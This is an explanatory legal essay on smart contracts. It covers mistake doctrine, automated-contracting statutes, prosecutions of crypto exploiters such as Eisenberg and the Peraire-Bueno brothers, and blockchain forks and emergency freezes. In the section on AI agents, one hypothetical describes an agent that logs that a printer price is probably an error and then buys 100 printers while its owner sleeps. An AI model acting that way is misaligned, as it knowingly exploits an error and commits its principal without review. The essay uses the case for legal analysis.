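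On these facts the dissent seems more persuasive. Under the majority's test, a programmer who picks an extreme price for a good technical reason, without thinking about who might pay it, is better off than a more careful one who works out that only a broken system would accept it. The weakness of Mance's test is that few cases are this clear. At 250 times the market price something has clearly failed, but at twice the price, during a crash, a judge would have to decide months later whether a reasonable trader would have seen an error or a panic.

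In the wrong-price loan from the first section, the borrower would probably lose a claim in mistake under the majority's approach if the stranger's software simply repaid every loan that the lending program made available. She was wrong about how the price feed would behave, and he had not set his software to look for faulty prices. She would have a better case if he had seen the wrong price and acted on it, though the court left open whether equity covers her kind of mistake. (He might then also face criminal charges, which are a separate matter.)

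### A second transaction

England has had less litigation and more advice. On 25 November 2021 the Law Commission of England and Wales, which recommends law reforms to the government, published its advice on smart legal contracts, which are legally binding contracts in which a program contains or performs some of the obligations. The Commission concluded that existing law could clearly support them, and *Law Commission's Work on Smart Legal Contracts* (Arya, 2021) described the remaining changes as incremental. The Singapore majority took a similar view of the law of mistake.

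The advice also bears on whether the borrower and the stranger have a contract. According to the barrister Jack Castle (2022), a blockchain program that offers to trade usually counts as an offer to everyone with access, and agreements between people who know each other only by pseudonyms are probably binding, although enforcing them is harder.

The Commission proposed resolving disputes about what code means with what the law firm Addleshaw Goddard summarises as a "reasonable coder" test. A judge asks what a person who understands code would take it to mean, which may differ from what the computer does. Suppose a program contains a rate labelled "yearly interest", but an error elsewhere makes it charge that rate every day. A reasonable coder would probably read the contract as setting a yearly rate. On that reading, the program failed to perform the contract correctly, so the lender would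 owe the borrower the excess and the judge would not need to undo the contract.

Sometimes the whole contract has to be undone, for example because one side lied to get the other to agree. A court normally does this by rescinding the contract, which means treating it as if it had never been made and putting both sides back where they were. On a blockchain, the original transfer stays in the record, but the Commission said a court can order the parties to make an "equal and opposite" second transaction. For the borrower and the stranger, this would be the complete reversal described in the first section, and the record would show both transactions.

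A permanent record is less of an obstacle than it first appears, because a court can order the defendant to return the tokens in a new transaction, much as a bank reverses a mistaken payment with a new entry. This works only if the court can identify the defendant and the defendant still has the tokens and the private key, which is why claimants often seek a freezing order first.

### Statutes that recognise automated contracts

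Most legislation in this area addresses an earlier worry, that a judge might refuse to recognise a contract because no human was involved. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every state has adopted, allows programs to form a contract even if nobody reviewed the result. Arizona in 2017 and Tennessee in 2018 added rules that bar courts from refusing to enforce a contract solely because it uses a smart contract. Illinois passed a similar law that took effect in 2020.

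Because of the word "solely", a smart contract in Arizona can still fail for fraud, mistake or illegality, like a paper one. These statutes do not specify what a judge should do when a contract is performed in a way nobody wanted. The 1999 Act, however, protects a person who makes an error while dealing with the other side's program, if the program gave them no chance to correct it. The person must promptly tell the other side about the error and must not keep the benefit. This covers someone who types 100 instead of 10, but not a trader whose own software goes wrong.

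The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) went further in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template that countries can copy into their own legislation. It adopted the text in July 2024, and the General Assembly recommended it to all states that December. Under the model law, a contract is not invalid merely because its terms are in code or because it relies on changing outside data, such as a price feed (UNCITRAL, 2025). A program's action is attributed to the person who uses the program to perform it, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. A surprising result does not change this attribution.

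Under Article 8, when a program acts for one party in a way that party could not reasonably have expected, the other party may not rely on the action if it knew, or should have known, that the first party did not expect it. The parties can agree to a different rule. The guide describes an unexpected action as one that would have led the party to refuse the contract, or to insist on fundamentally different terms, had it known beforehand. The article covers unexpected actions caused by bugs, transmission errors or outside interference, as well as those of programs that work as designed.

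Article 8 might have changed the result in *Quoine*. The platform's purchases would count as the customers' actions, and the customers could hardly have expected to pay 250 times the market price. But the article does not say when B2C2 had to know this. Nobody at B2C2 was watching at midnight, but Boonen understood by 6:15, before the company tried to hold Quoine to the trades. A judge could therefore follow either the majority or Mance. Quoine might still have lost, because its irreversibility clause could count as an agreement to a different rule. The drafters considered a separate rule on how to find a party's state of mind when a program acts, but left the question to judges.

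Article 8 is also optional. The drafters thought that existing law could deal with unexpected results and that a new rule might interfere with it, but they included one for countries that wanted it. According to the guide, the article does not displace a trading platform's own rules for reversing erroneous trades. A platform that writes such a rule clearly and properly notifies users of it is in a much better position than Quoine was.

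There are few signs of adoption so far. The table of enactments that UNCITRAL (2026) issued on 1 September has columns for model laws up to 2022 but none for this one. In a note on merging its e-commerce texts, UNCITRAL (2026) called their uptake uneven. The Parliament of Mauritius' *The Electronic Transactions (Amendment) Act 2026* (2026) takes up part of the idea. It protects contracts that programs form or perform without human review and lets people withdraw typing errors, but it has no equivalent of Article 8. It takes effect on a date the government has to proclaim.

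The Commonwealth's 2025 Model Law on Digital Trade also covers automated contracting, as the Cambridge International Law Journal explains. *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, a post on the Canadian legal site Slaw, describes it as a way to help member countries adopt UNCITRAL's newer texts. More than 100 jurisdictions now have versions of UNCITRAL's 1996 model law on e-commerce, so slow adoption in the first two years is weak evidence that the new one will fail.

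### Contracts made by AI agents

Boonen's software could do only what he had written. An AI agent, a program that uses a language model to choose its own steps towards a goal, may respond differently to the same request on different days, and its user probably doesn't know how it was trained. The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop when computers could be said to have "a mind of their own", and the appeal judges based their reasoning on deterministic programs. There are still few decisions on contracts made by AI agents, and most of the detailed work has come from drafting bodies.

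Suppose a traveller asks an agent to book a room for less than £200, and it books one for £2,000. Under the Model Law, the booking counts as hers because she used the agent for that purpose. Article 8 doesn't help her against the hotel. Although she could not reasonably have expected the price, the hotel sells rooms at £2,000 and has no reason to know that she didn't want one. She might have a claim against the company that supplied the agent, but the Model Law leaves that to other law. The result is harsh but defensible, since the hotel has done nothing unusual and she chose the agent.

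The majority's test in *Quoine* is harder to apply here because the engineers who trained the model knew nothing about the hotel, so asking what they intended would usually not help. But the judgment also refers to the knowledge of "the person running the algorithm", which a court could consider instead. For an AI agent, that person would usually be the user or the business that deployed it, which matches the Model Law's choice.

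Contract terms can settle some of this in advance. The European Law Institute, a body of scholars and practitioners, adopted model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts in 2025. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains terms that companies could put into their agreements. The May 2026 version is a working draft that the institute has not approved.

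AI agents may also leave evidence that Boonen's software could not, because many of them write out their reasoning as they work. Suppose an agent records in its log that a £66 price for a printer is probably an error, then buys 100 of the printers while its owner is asleep. A human buyer who thought the same would lose the printers, as the buyers did in 2005. Under the majority's test, the owner might keep them, because no person knew of the mistake before the sale. Under Mance's test, the owner would lose them, because any reasonable buyer who saw the price would have recognised the error. A court that followed the majority would have to decide whether to treat the owner as knowing what was in the log.

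## Is it a crime to take what the code allows?

A civil court can take back the profit somebody made from another person's mistake. A criminal court can send him to prison, and prosecutors in several countries have charged people who drained smart contracts by using them exactly as written. The defendants rely on the bolder version of "code is law". The program's rules were public, they sent it a valid transaction, and it paid out. Nobody was deceived, they say, because a program holds no beliefs, and nothing was taken without permission, because the program was the only gatekeeper and it let them in. (Prosecutors have also charged people for building programs that criminals use, as in the Tornado Cash case, but that raises different issues.)

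### What prosecutors have to prove

Theft means taking someone's property without their consent, and courts were applying that rule to machines long before blockchains. In 1887 an English court upheld the larceny conviction of a man who used a metal disc instead of a penny to get a cigarette from a vending machine. In *Kennison v Daire* (1986), an Australian had closed his bank account but kept the card, and he used it to withdraw $200 from a cash machine that was offline. The bank had programmed the machine to pay any cardholder with a valid PIN when it could not check accounts. The High Court of Australia held that this was still larceny, because the bank had not consented to paying people who had no account.

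These cases count against treating a program's acceptance as the owner's consent. But in those cases everyone knew what the cigarette seller and the bank wanted. A lending program on a blockchain may have thousands of depositors and no owner, and its builders may have published nothing about its purpose except the code.

Fraud requires a lie or something close to one. American prosecutors in these cases most often use the wire fraud statute, which requires them to prove a scheme to obtain money or property through a false statement that is material, meaning capable of influencing the recipient's decision. English judges used to doubt that anyone could deceive a machine, but under the Fraud Act 2006 a false statement submitted to a device can be the basis for a fraud charge.

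The third kind of charge is computer crime. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who enter parts of a computer system that are closed to them, which is a poor fit for a smart contract that anyone may use. The Act also makes it an offence to intentionally damage a computer without authorisation, even if the person deceived no one and didn't break in. "Damage" includes impairing the integrity of data or a program.

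Prosecutors had trouble with the offence of exceeding authorised access to a computer well before the blockchain cases. Two gamblers discovered that a certain sequence of button presses made some video poker machines pay out old wins at higher stakes. Federal prosecutors in Nevada charged them with this offence, but dropped the charge in 2013 and later dropped the rest of the case.

| Case | Sum taken | Main charges | Outcome |
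|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenberg (Mango Markets, 2022) | $110 million | Commodities fraud, market manipulation, wire fraud | Convicted 2024; judge set aside all three verdicts in May 2025; prosecutors appealed |
| Peraire-Bueno brothers (Ethereum trading bots, 2023) | $25 million | Wire fraud and two conspiracy charges | Mistrial November 2025; judge acquitted them in November 2026 |
| Platypus (2023) | $8.5 million | Unlawful access to a computer system, fraud, money laundering | Paris court acquitted both defendants in December 2023 |
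| Medjedovic (Indexed Finance, 2021; KyberSwap, 2023) | About $65 million | Wire fraud, computer damage, attempted extortion, money laundering | US charges unsealed in February 2025 while he was at large |
| Spalletta (Uranium Finance, 2021) | $53 million | Computer fraud, money laundering | Jury convicted him in October 2026 |

### Mango Markets and the word "borrow"

Mango Markets was a trading and lending platform run by smart contracts. Users could borrow against the value of their positions, including bets on the price of Mango's own token, MNGO. In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg used one of his accounts to sell another a very large bet that MNGO would rise. Then he bought MNGO on other exchanges, whose prices fed into Mango's, and the price rose more than tenfold in under an hour. He borrowed about $110 million against the winning account's paper gains, most of what other users had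 deposited, and withdrew the money.

Eisenberg called this a legal trading strategy. Mango's token holders voted for a deal in which he returned about $67 million and they agreed not to pursue a criminal case, but their vote did not bind the government. In April 2024 a Manhattan jury convicted him on all three counts.

On 23 May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian set the verdicts aside, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025). The two commodities counts failed on venue, the rule that prosecutors must try a case where the crime took place. Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico. According to *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025), a note by the American law firm Venable, the government offered two links to Manhattan's federal district. A vendor's staff in Manhattan had helped detect the manipulation, and an investor in Poughkeepsie had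 tried and failed to withdraw tokens. The judge held that neither was part of the crime.

Only the wire fraud count depended on what Eisenberg had told the program, and Judge Subramanian acquitted him of it. Prosecutors argued that by pressing "borrow" he had promised to repay and had implied that his collateral was valuable. Subramanian replied that Mango had no terms of service and that no evidence showed the borrow function carried any duty to repay. Mango's software had measured the collateral itself, so Eisenberg had said nothing untrue about it.

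Prosecutors have appealed. In a brief described in DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*, they argue that "borrow" ordinarily means an intention to repay, and that Mango's user guide told borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral until they had repaid. They also argue that the program wasn't special, because banks approve loans by software too, and the people who controlled Mango could pause or change it, as they did after the exploit. The appeal appeared to still be pending in early December 2026.

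The point about the user guide is strong because it gives a jury something besides the code to show what borrowing meant on Mango. The point about collateral is weaker. Eisenberg's price was false in the sense that his own buying had produced it, but the manipulation charge was meant to cover pushing up a price. The argument that the code allowed what he did helped him little on that charge. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) explains that a platform's functions can shape what its own users may expect of each other, but the judge did not think they mattered to trades on other platforms. The government could therefore bring the manipulation charges again in the right district.

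### Twelve seconds on Ethereum

The victims in the second American case ran trading bots that profited at other traders' expense. When someone is about to buy a token on Ethereum, a "sandwich" bot buys it first, then sells it after the customer's purchase has pushed up the price. The customer pays more, and the bot's operator keeps the difference.

Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, brothers who had studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set a trap for these bots in April 2023. *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) describes how the trap worked. The brothers ran a validator, one of the computers that take turns adding blocks of transactions to Ethereum. Most validators leave the ordering of transactions to specialists. A go-between called a relay shows the validator only a summary of the proposed block, which the validator has to sign before it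 sees the contents. This is meant to stop the validator from stealing the trades inside.

The brothers sent out eight purchases as bait, and the bots bought the same little-traded tokens ahead of them. The brothers' validator signed a summary of the block in which two important fields were set to zero. The relay did not check those fields and handed over the block's contents. The brothers then replaced their bait with sales, so the bots paid high prices for tokens they could not resell. One bot spent $2.3 million on tokens worth $8.25.

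Prosecutors charged wire fraud. One of their theories was that anyone who runs a validator implicitly promises to behave as an "honest validator", a term from Ethereum's technical documents. Coin Center (2025), a cryptocurrency policy group, filed a brief against that theory. The defence compared the trade for the jury to stealing a base in baseball, Blockworks reported, and both sides presented the trial as a test of whether code is law. The jury deadlocked in November 2025.

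The defence then asked Judge Jessica Clarke for an acquittal and relied on Eisenberg's, since Ethereum and the relay software also had no terms of service. According to DL News, Clarke asked about the "slashing penalty", which Ethereum's software imposes on a validator that signs conflicting blocks. It was a good question, because the penalty means that part of this conduct broke the code's own rules. A defendant can answer that the penalty was simply the price of signing conflicting blocks, which the brothers paid.

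On 16 November 2026 Clarke acquitted both brothers on every count. The zeros in the summary were false, but she found them immaterial because they "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient". She accepted that the scheme may have frustrated the spirit of the software, and described Ethereum as "a trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* quotes her as writing that the trades "were not placed on a regulated market with rules prohibiting this conduct."

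Her reasoning on materiality follows the legal test closely, but it has the odd consequence that the worse the software's checks are, the harder it is to prove fraud. If the relay had checked the fields, the lie would have been material and would also have failed. A lie on a form could influence a person who skims it, because he might read the false line, but software cannot be influenced by a field it never reads.

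Some of the trade press, including Toon (2026) in *Code is Law*, took the result as a victory for the slogan. Clarke had been careful not to endorse it, writing that she was not deciding whether the conduct was right or whether it broke laws that prosecutors had not charged.

Prosecutors cannot appeal this acquittal, though they can appeal Eisenberg's. A 1977 Supreme Court decision bars the government from appealing when a judge acquits after a jury has deadlocked, because a successful appeal would mean a second trial. Eisenberg's jury had reached a verdict, which the appeal judges could restore without a new trial. Prosecutors could probably still charge the brothers with a different offence, such as computer damage, until the usual five-year limit runs out in April 2028.

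### Platypus and the French penal code

Platypus was a trading platform that also issued a stablecoin against deposits. In February 2023 a man whom the French press named only as Mohammed M. found that its emergency withdrawal function let borrowers take back their collateral without first repaying their loans. He used it to take about $8.5 million. Most of the money got stuck in his own smart contract, which gave him no way to withdraw it. Platypus, with help from a security firm, used a flaw in that contract to recover about $2.4 million.

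French police arrested him and his brother within days. He said he was an ethical hacker who had meant to return the money for a 10% reward. In December 2023 a Paris criminal court acquitted both men. French law punishes fraudulent access to a computer system, but Platypus had opened its contract to everyone. Fraud, in the French code, means using a false name or some other trick to deceive a person or a company, and he had only called a function that did what its code provided. The court left Platypus free to bring a civil claim for its losses.

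A French court reached much the same conclusion as the two American judges under a differently worded statute, about a year and a half before Subramanian and almost three years before Clarke. All three considered offences designed for deception and unauthorised access, and found neither.

### Medjedovic's two exploits

Andean Medjedovic, a Canadian, has stated the "code is law" defence more openly than anyone else discussed here, but he has avoided the courts where he could have argued it. In October 2021 he used large borrowed sums to distort prices inside Indexed Finance, a set of smart contracts that held baskets of tokens, and bought about $16 million worth of tokens very cheaply. He said publicly that he had simply out-traded the other users.

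A company that had lost tokens sued Medjedovic in Ontario. The judge ordered that a neutral party hold the tokens until trial, and issued a warrant for Medjedovic's arrest for contempt when he did not comply or appear. In that order, the judge decided only that the claim deserved a trial, not who was right.

American prosecutors later charged him over Indexed Finance and over KyberSwap, an exchange that lost about $49 million in November 2023. They allege that he traded to make the programs miscalculate, and they treat the misleading trades themselves as the deception, a theory close to the one that failed against Eisenberg. But two of the charges, computer damage and attempted extortion, don't depend on that theory. For the extortion charge, they allege that after the KyberSwap exploit he demanded control of the company behind the exchange in return for some of the money, which no smart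 contract permitted.

### Uranium Finance

Of the recent American prosecutions on this list, only the Uranium Finance case ended in a conviction that still stands, and it did not depend on a lie. Uranium Finance was a short-lived exchange whose smart contracts held pools of paired tokens. After each trade, a contract of this type multiplies the pool's two balances and rejects the trade if the product has fallen. Uranium's builders changed a scaling number in one part of this check and forgot to change it in another, which made the check 100 times too lenient. If a pool held 1,000 of each token, the product was 1,000,000, but the contract would accept any trade that left a product of at least 10,000. A trader could therefore pay in almost nothing and take 990 of the 1,000 tokens on the other side.

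In April 2021, somebody used this error after a smaller theft through a different bug. Together, the two took about $53 million. Prosecutors charged Jonathan Spalletta, a cybersecurity consultant from Maryland. In July 2026, his lawyers told the judge that he had done nothing malicious with the exchange's code, according to Law360's *No Hack Involved In Alleged $53M Crypto Heist, Judge Hears*. The case still went to trial in September.

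Law360's *Uranium Heist Didn't 'Damage' Crypto Exchange, Jury Hears* reports that the defence attacked the computer fraud charge in closing arguments by saying that taking the money had not damaged the exchange. This argument applies "code is law" to the wording of the statute. The contracts' code was unchanged afterwards, and the balances had changed only in a way that the code accepted. Prosecutors argued that the two thefts had brought the exchange to an end, according to Law360's *Feds Wrap Up Case In $53M Uranium Finance Theft Trial*.

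The jury convicted Spalletta on 7 October 2026 of computer fraud and money laundering, the charges McClallen (2026) gives in *Maryland Man Convicted of $50M Crypto Heist*. Law360's *Cyber Consultant Convicted Of $53M Uranium Finance Heist* reports that the jury took about two hours. We can infer little about the legal point from that speed. The defence had also disputed that he was the person at the keyboard, and the jurors had seen a chat, quoted in the title of Law360's *Uranium Finance Jury Sees 'I Did A Crypto Heist' Chat*, that must have made that denial hard to believe. Juries give no reasons, and whether draining a pool counts as "damage" is the sort of question a judge or an appeal court can reopen. Subramanian overturned Eisenberg's verdict 13 months after the jury gave it.

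### How far the defence goes

None of these courts has held that whatever a program permits is lawful. DL News calls the Eisenberg acquittal a rare courtroom victory for people who believe that, and in practice it was, but Subramanian and Clarke ruled more narrowly. They found that prosecutors who allege a lie must prove it, and that a lie is hard to find when the defendant dealt only with software and nobody wrote down any rules besides the code.

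Even that smaller holding gives the code considerable legal weight. If a platform has no terms of use, its code is most of the evidence of what users may expect from each other, and a judge has little else to hold a defendant to. A builder can change this by publishing terms that forbid exploiting errors, though terms alone would not make every breach a crime. American courts have been wary of reading computer crime statutes that broadly, because a great many people break some website's terms every week.

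The defence also does better with judges than with juries. Jurors convicted Eisenberg and Spalletta and split over the Peraire-Bueno brothers. To a juror, a man who exploits a typing error to empty a pool of other people's savings has stolen them, and the old cash machine case suggests that this could be theft in law too. The judges did not necessarily disagree, because they had to decide whether the facts fitted the offence that prosecutors had picked, usually wire fraud.

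A serious argument for the judges' caution is that people should be able to find out what is criminal before they act. The "spirit" of a piece of software is a poor guide to that, particularly in a market where the supposed victims make their living by exploiting other users. This argument applies fairly well to the Ethereum bots but badly to Uranium, because the depositors in Uranium's pools never agreed to lose everything to a misplaced number, and no sensible reader of the code would think they had.

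If the stranger in the wrong-price loan merely noticed that the feed was wrong and repaid the debt, he would probably be safe from a wire fraud charge in the United States, because he told the program nothing false. If he had moved the price himself by trading elsewhere, he could, like Eisenberg, face a manipulation charge in the right district. Whether he may keep the tokens is a separate question. The borrower may still have a civil claim for fraud that a prosecutor cannot prove beyond reasonable doubt, because the civil standard of proof is lower, and can also rely on mistake or unjust enrichment.

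## Who can change a blockchain's record, and when have they done it?

Convicting a thief does not return stolen assets, because the blockchain still lists them at an address he controls. But people have used two methods to move assets without the holder's private key. Enough of a network's participants can adopt new rules, or the people holding the right keys can replace the code the assets depend on, if that code is upgradeable.

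### New rules or new code

Most years, Ethereum's users install new rules to add features, and nearly all users switch at an agreed block. A soft fork only tightens the rules, so old software still accepts the new blocks. A hard fork permits something the old rules forbid, such as moving coins without a signature, so old software rejects the new blocks and anyone still running it ends up with a separate record.

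The new rules can make any change to the record, including emptying a particular address, but they have no practical effect unless other people accept them. A user could award himself a million coins, but they would be worthless if no exchange would buy them.

Bitcoin's users changed its record in August 2010, 19 months after the network started. A bug had let somebody create 184 billion bitcoins, although the intended maximum was 21 million. Developers published corrected software within hours, most of the network's computing power moved to it, and the blocks containing the new coins dropped out of the accepted record.

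Replacing a contract's code takes far fewer people than a fork. An upgradeable contract usually has two parts. Users send their assets to one contract, which passes every request to a second contract that contains the instructions. The key holders can point the first contract at different instructions, which changes the rules for every user at once. Depending on the design, this may require one signature, several signatures, or a vote followed by a waiting period. Users can reject a fork by continuing to use the old record, but their only way to reject an upgrade is to withdraw their assets, if they hear about it in time.

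### The DAO

The DAO was meant to work as a venture capital fund without managers. In the spring of 2016, investors bought its tokens with about $150 million worth of ether, and they were to vote on which projects to support. According to its website, the code was the whole agreement, and no English explanation could add to it or alter it. The investors had accepted these terms in writing, and the terms were close to the bolder meaning of "code is law".

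On 17 June 2016 an attacker began draining the fund. Investors could withdraw their share, but the fund's contract sent the ether before reducing the investor's balance. The attacker's contract responded to each payment by requesting another before the balance changed. About 3.6 million ether left the fund, roughly a third of its money, worth $50–60 million at the time, according to *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* (2026), an article by the English law firm Travers Smith.

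The DAO's rules kept the ether in an offshoot of the fund for several weeks, which gave people time to argue over a response. Developers first proposed a soft fork under which miners, the computers that then added blocks to Ethereum, would refuse any transaction moving The DAO's ether. Researchers found that an attacker could use the soft fork to overload miners with work that paid no fees, so developers dropped the idea and were left with a hard fork.

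Supporters of the fork said that investors had plainly been robbed and that the thief would otherwise hold more than 4% of all ether. Opponents said that investors had accepted the code with its faults, and that a network able to undo one theft would soon face pressure to undo other things. Several prominent Ethereum developers had also been "curators" of The DAO, with a role in vetting its proposals, so they were not neutral. An anonymous letter, supposedly from the attacker but never authenticated, called the withdrawal a legitimate use of the program and the fork a seizure.

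Ether holders then voted, with one vote per coin. About 87% of the votes supported the fork, but holders of only about 5% of all ether took part. The vote was not binding, but the developers of the most widely used Ethereum software relied on it to choose the default setting. On 20 July 2016, at block 1,920,000, the new software moved the ether of The DAO and its offshoots into a contract from which investors could withdraw what they had paid. The theft is still on record, and the fork changed balances only from that block onwards, so Travers Smith overstates it a little in describing this as rewriting the blockchain's history.

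A minority refused to install the change and kept using the old record, now called Ethereum Classic. Within days an exchange was trading its coins. Anyone who had owned ether before the split now owned the same amount on both records, and on the old one the attacker still had the 3.6 million ether. The forked version kept the name Ethereum and most of the users.

Ethereum Classic's record proved easier to alter than Ethereum's, although its supporters believed that nobody should alter a blockchain's record. In January 2019 and again in August 2020, attackers gathered more computing power than all the other miners combined and replaced recent stretches of the record, which let them spend the same coins twice. Gathering that much power was cheap because few people maintained the record.

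### The Parity wallets

Ethereum's users faced a second request for a rescue 16 months after the fork. Parity Technologies, co-founded by Ethereum co-founder Gavin Wood, had written a wallet contract that required several people's signatures to release money. In July 2017, a thief exploited a flaw in it. In the corrected version, hundreds of wallets depended on one shared contract for most of their instructions, and Parity had left that contract without an owner.

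On 6 November 2017 a user calling himself devops199 made himself the owner of the code library shared by Parity's multi-signature wallets, then triggered its self-destruct function. He wrote on a developers' site that he had killed it by accident. The wallets still held their ether but no longer had the instructions for sending it. About 514,000 ether in 587 wallets, then worth some $150 million, has been stuck ever since.

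In April 2018 a Parity developer proposed a hard fork that would put a repaired copy of the shared contract back at the same address, so that the wallets would work again. On ownership, this was a stronger case than The DAO's, because nobody disputed whose ether it was and nobody would have lost any. But in another non-binding vote weighted by ether, 55% opposed the rescue and 39% supported it. Parity, whose software ran a large share of Ethereum's computers, said it did not intend to split the network, and the proposal lapsed.

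Opponents objected that the company had caused the loss itself and had ignored a suggestion, made months earlier, that would have secured the contract. More than half the trapped ether belonged to Polkadot, another of Wood's projects, so a rescue would have looked like a favour to insiders. Many people had accepted the DAO fork as a single exception and feared that a second would make forks available to anyone with enough influence. No thief was about to take the ether, so there was no deadline. Ethereum had also grown to carry thousands of other tokens by 2018. A split would have left two copies of each, and every issuer would have had to decide which copy to honour.

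In February 2018, a volunteer editor of Ethereum's formal proposals resigned after objecting to a general procedure for recovering lost funds, because he thought helping with it might break Japanese criminal law on tampering with electronic records.

The two episodes suggest that the strength of the victims' claim to their money is a poor predictor of a fork. Unlike the Parity case, the DAO case had a deadline and a very large number of people who would lose if nothing happened. The network was also barely a year old then, with little built on it that a split could damage. Those conditions have become much rarer on the large blockchains, so the route through replaceable code now matters more.

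### Moving ether without the key

Kelp DAO issues rsETH, a token that represents ether its customers have deposited to earn rewards. A bridge, which is software for moving tokens between blockchains, released rsETH on one blockchain after receiving a message that matching tokens were locked on another. Only one verifier had to confirm the message. On 18 April 2026, attackers got that verifier to approve a false message and received 116,500 unbacked rsETH, nominally worth about $292 million. They used these as collateral to borrow about $230 million in ether, mainly from a lending program called Aave. About 30,766 of that ether, worth about $71 million, was at an address on the Arbitrum blockchain.

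Arbitrum is a layer-2 network, a blockchain that processes transactions cheaply and stores the results on Ethereum. It depends on upgradeable contracts on Ethereum. Holders of Arbitrum's token, ARB, can change these contracts by a vote followed by long waiting periods. In an emergency, nine of the twelve members of its Security Council can change them immediately.

The council described its action in the Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), a post on Arbitrum's governance forum. Contributors to the project prepared a single Ethereum transaction, and council members checked it before signing. The transaction replaced the code of the Inbox, the contract that carries messages from Ethereum to Arbitrum, with a version that could send messages in somebody else's name. It then sent one message as if from the attacker's address, transferring the ether to an address from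 which only a further governance decision can release it, and restored the original code. If any step had failed, none would have taken effect. Arbitrum's computers processed the transfer as though the attacker had ordered it, without a signature from his private key.

Some sources date the freeze to 20 April and others to 21 April. It happened late on 20 April in New York, when it was already 21 April in Europe. The council's post gives 11:26 p.m. New York time on the 21st, but that date must be a mistake. Arbitrum's announcement, as quoted in The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit*, gives the same time on the 20th, and The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* appeared an hour later, at 12:26 a.m. on the 21st.

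Travers Smith reports that a council member spoke afterwards of "countless hours of debates, technical, practical, ethical and political". Arbitrum said that law enforcement had provided information about the attacker's identity. Most replies on the forum thanked the council, but several were uneasy. One user noted that the council had moved ether without its holder's consent and asked whether the authorities had requested the move. Another pointed out that no published criteria governed when the council could do this again. Robby Greenfield, who called the freeze the right decision, wrote that the ability to impersonate any address was "a general-purpose power embedded in the upgrade authority." He contrasted the freeze with the response at Aave, whose governance was too slow to adjust its lending limits while the damage spread.

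Greenfield is right that nothing in the code limits the power to thefts, but nine signatures could always have replaced the Inbox, and the freeze mostly made people notice. Travers Smith thinks many users did not know this because they regard a layer-2 network as infrastructure, more like Ethereum itself than a company's app. Greenfield's claim that the council acted "within hours" is too generous, because more than two days passed between the theft and the freeze. The attacker could have moved this ether during that time, as he had moved the rest.

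Giving up the power would also have costs. In May the Arbitrum Foundation reported another emergency action, which repaired a flaw in the contracts that carry out ARB holders' votes. No money was at risk and hardly anyone objected. Emergency keys exist mainly for repairs like this, but a key that can install a repair can install other code as well. (Waiting periods and published criteria can limit such a power, usually by making it slower.)

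### North Korea's creditors

Aave, Kelp DAO and others asked ARB holders to release the ether to a relief effort for the theft's victims. The American lawyer Charlie Gerstein got a New York federal court's permission to serve a restraining notice on "Arbitrum DAO", and on the evening of 1 May he posted it in the forum thread about that proposal, *[Constitutional] AIP*. Under New York law, such a notice forbids anyone holding a debtor's property to move it, and Gerstein included a warning that disobedience was punishable as contempt of court. The creditors' lawyers had signed the notice themselves, as New York procedure allows, though news reports often called it a court order.

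His clients, who had no connection to Kelp DAO, held three unpaid judgments against North Korea: $378 million from 2010, $330 million from 2015 and $169 million from 2016. The 2015 judgment belongs to relatives of a Christian minister whom, DL News reports, North Korean agents abducted in 2000 and presumably killed. LayerZero, the company behind the bridge's messaging system, had blamed the theft on the Lazarus Group, North Korean state hackers. The creditors argued that if this was right, the frozen ether was North Korean property, and American law lets victims of state-sponsored terrorism collect from such property.

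Aave LLC, an American company that works on the lending program, filed an emergency motion on 4 May. "A thief does not own what he steals," its founder Stani Kulechov said, according to The Block's *Aave fights court-ordered $73 million ETH freeze* (2026). He compared the case to a bystander recovering diamonds that a robber has taken from a jeweller. The motion also argued that the creditors had no admissible evidence tying the theft to North Korea, and it asked for a bond of at least $300 million if the notice stayed in force. The creditors had stated that courts had held DAOs to be general partnerships, which the motion called "flatly false", according to yyctrader's *Aave Asks Court to Vacate Restraining Notice Targeting Recovered Kelp DAO Assets* (The Defiant). Partners are personally liable for a partnership's debts, so a ruling that DAOs are partnerships would have worried anyone who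 votes with ARB.

The creditors, who were victims of North Korea, answered that the attacker had committed fraud, not theft. ForkLog's *Lawyers Reclassify North Korean Hack of Kelp as Credit Fraud* quotes their brief as saying that North Korea "borrowed assets from Aave users and did not return them". American law often treats someone who obtains property by fraud as its owner until the victim cancels the deal, so the creditors' argument implied that North Korea's hackers had lawfully owned the ether, at least for a while.

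The argument has some merit, because Aave's program did lend the ether under its own rules, against collateral it had accepted. Eisenberg's case also raised the question of whether pressing "borrow" carries a promise to repay. The answer there helped decide whether he had lied, and here it may decide who owned $71 million. The argument is weaker on what follows from the loan, since victims of fraud can still cancel the transaction, and a court can impose a constructive trust, which requires whoever holds the property to hold it for the people with the better claim.

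The creditors also used Aave's terms of service against it, according to Coin Insider's *North Korea Terror Victims Say Aave Was Defrauded, Not Robbed*. They argued that Aave had no standing to fight over its users' assets in court because it tells users that it doesn't control those assets.

On 8 May Judge Margaret Garnett changed the notice so that ARB holders could vote to send the ether to Aave LLC. Her order protected anyone who started the vote, voted or helped with the transfer from being held in violation of the notice. In return, the restraint would still apply to the ether after the transfer and would bind Aave LLC as if the creditors had served it directly. She "reserves decision on all other matters", yyctrader reports in *Court Greenlights Arbitrum DAO Vote to Move $71M in Recovered Kelp ETH*.

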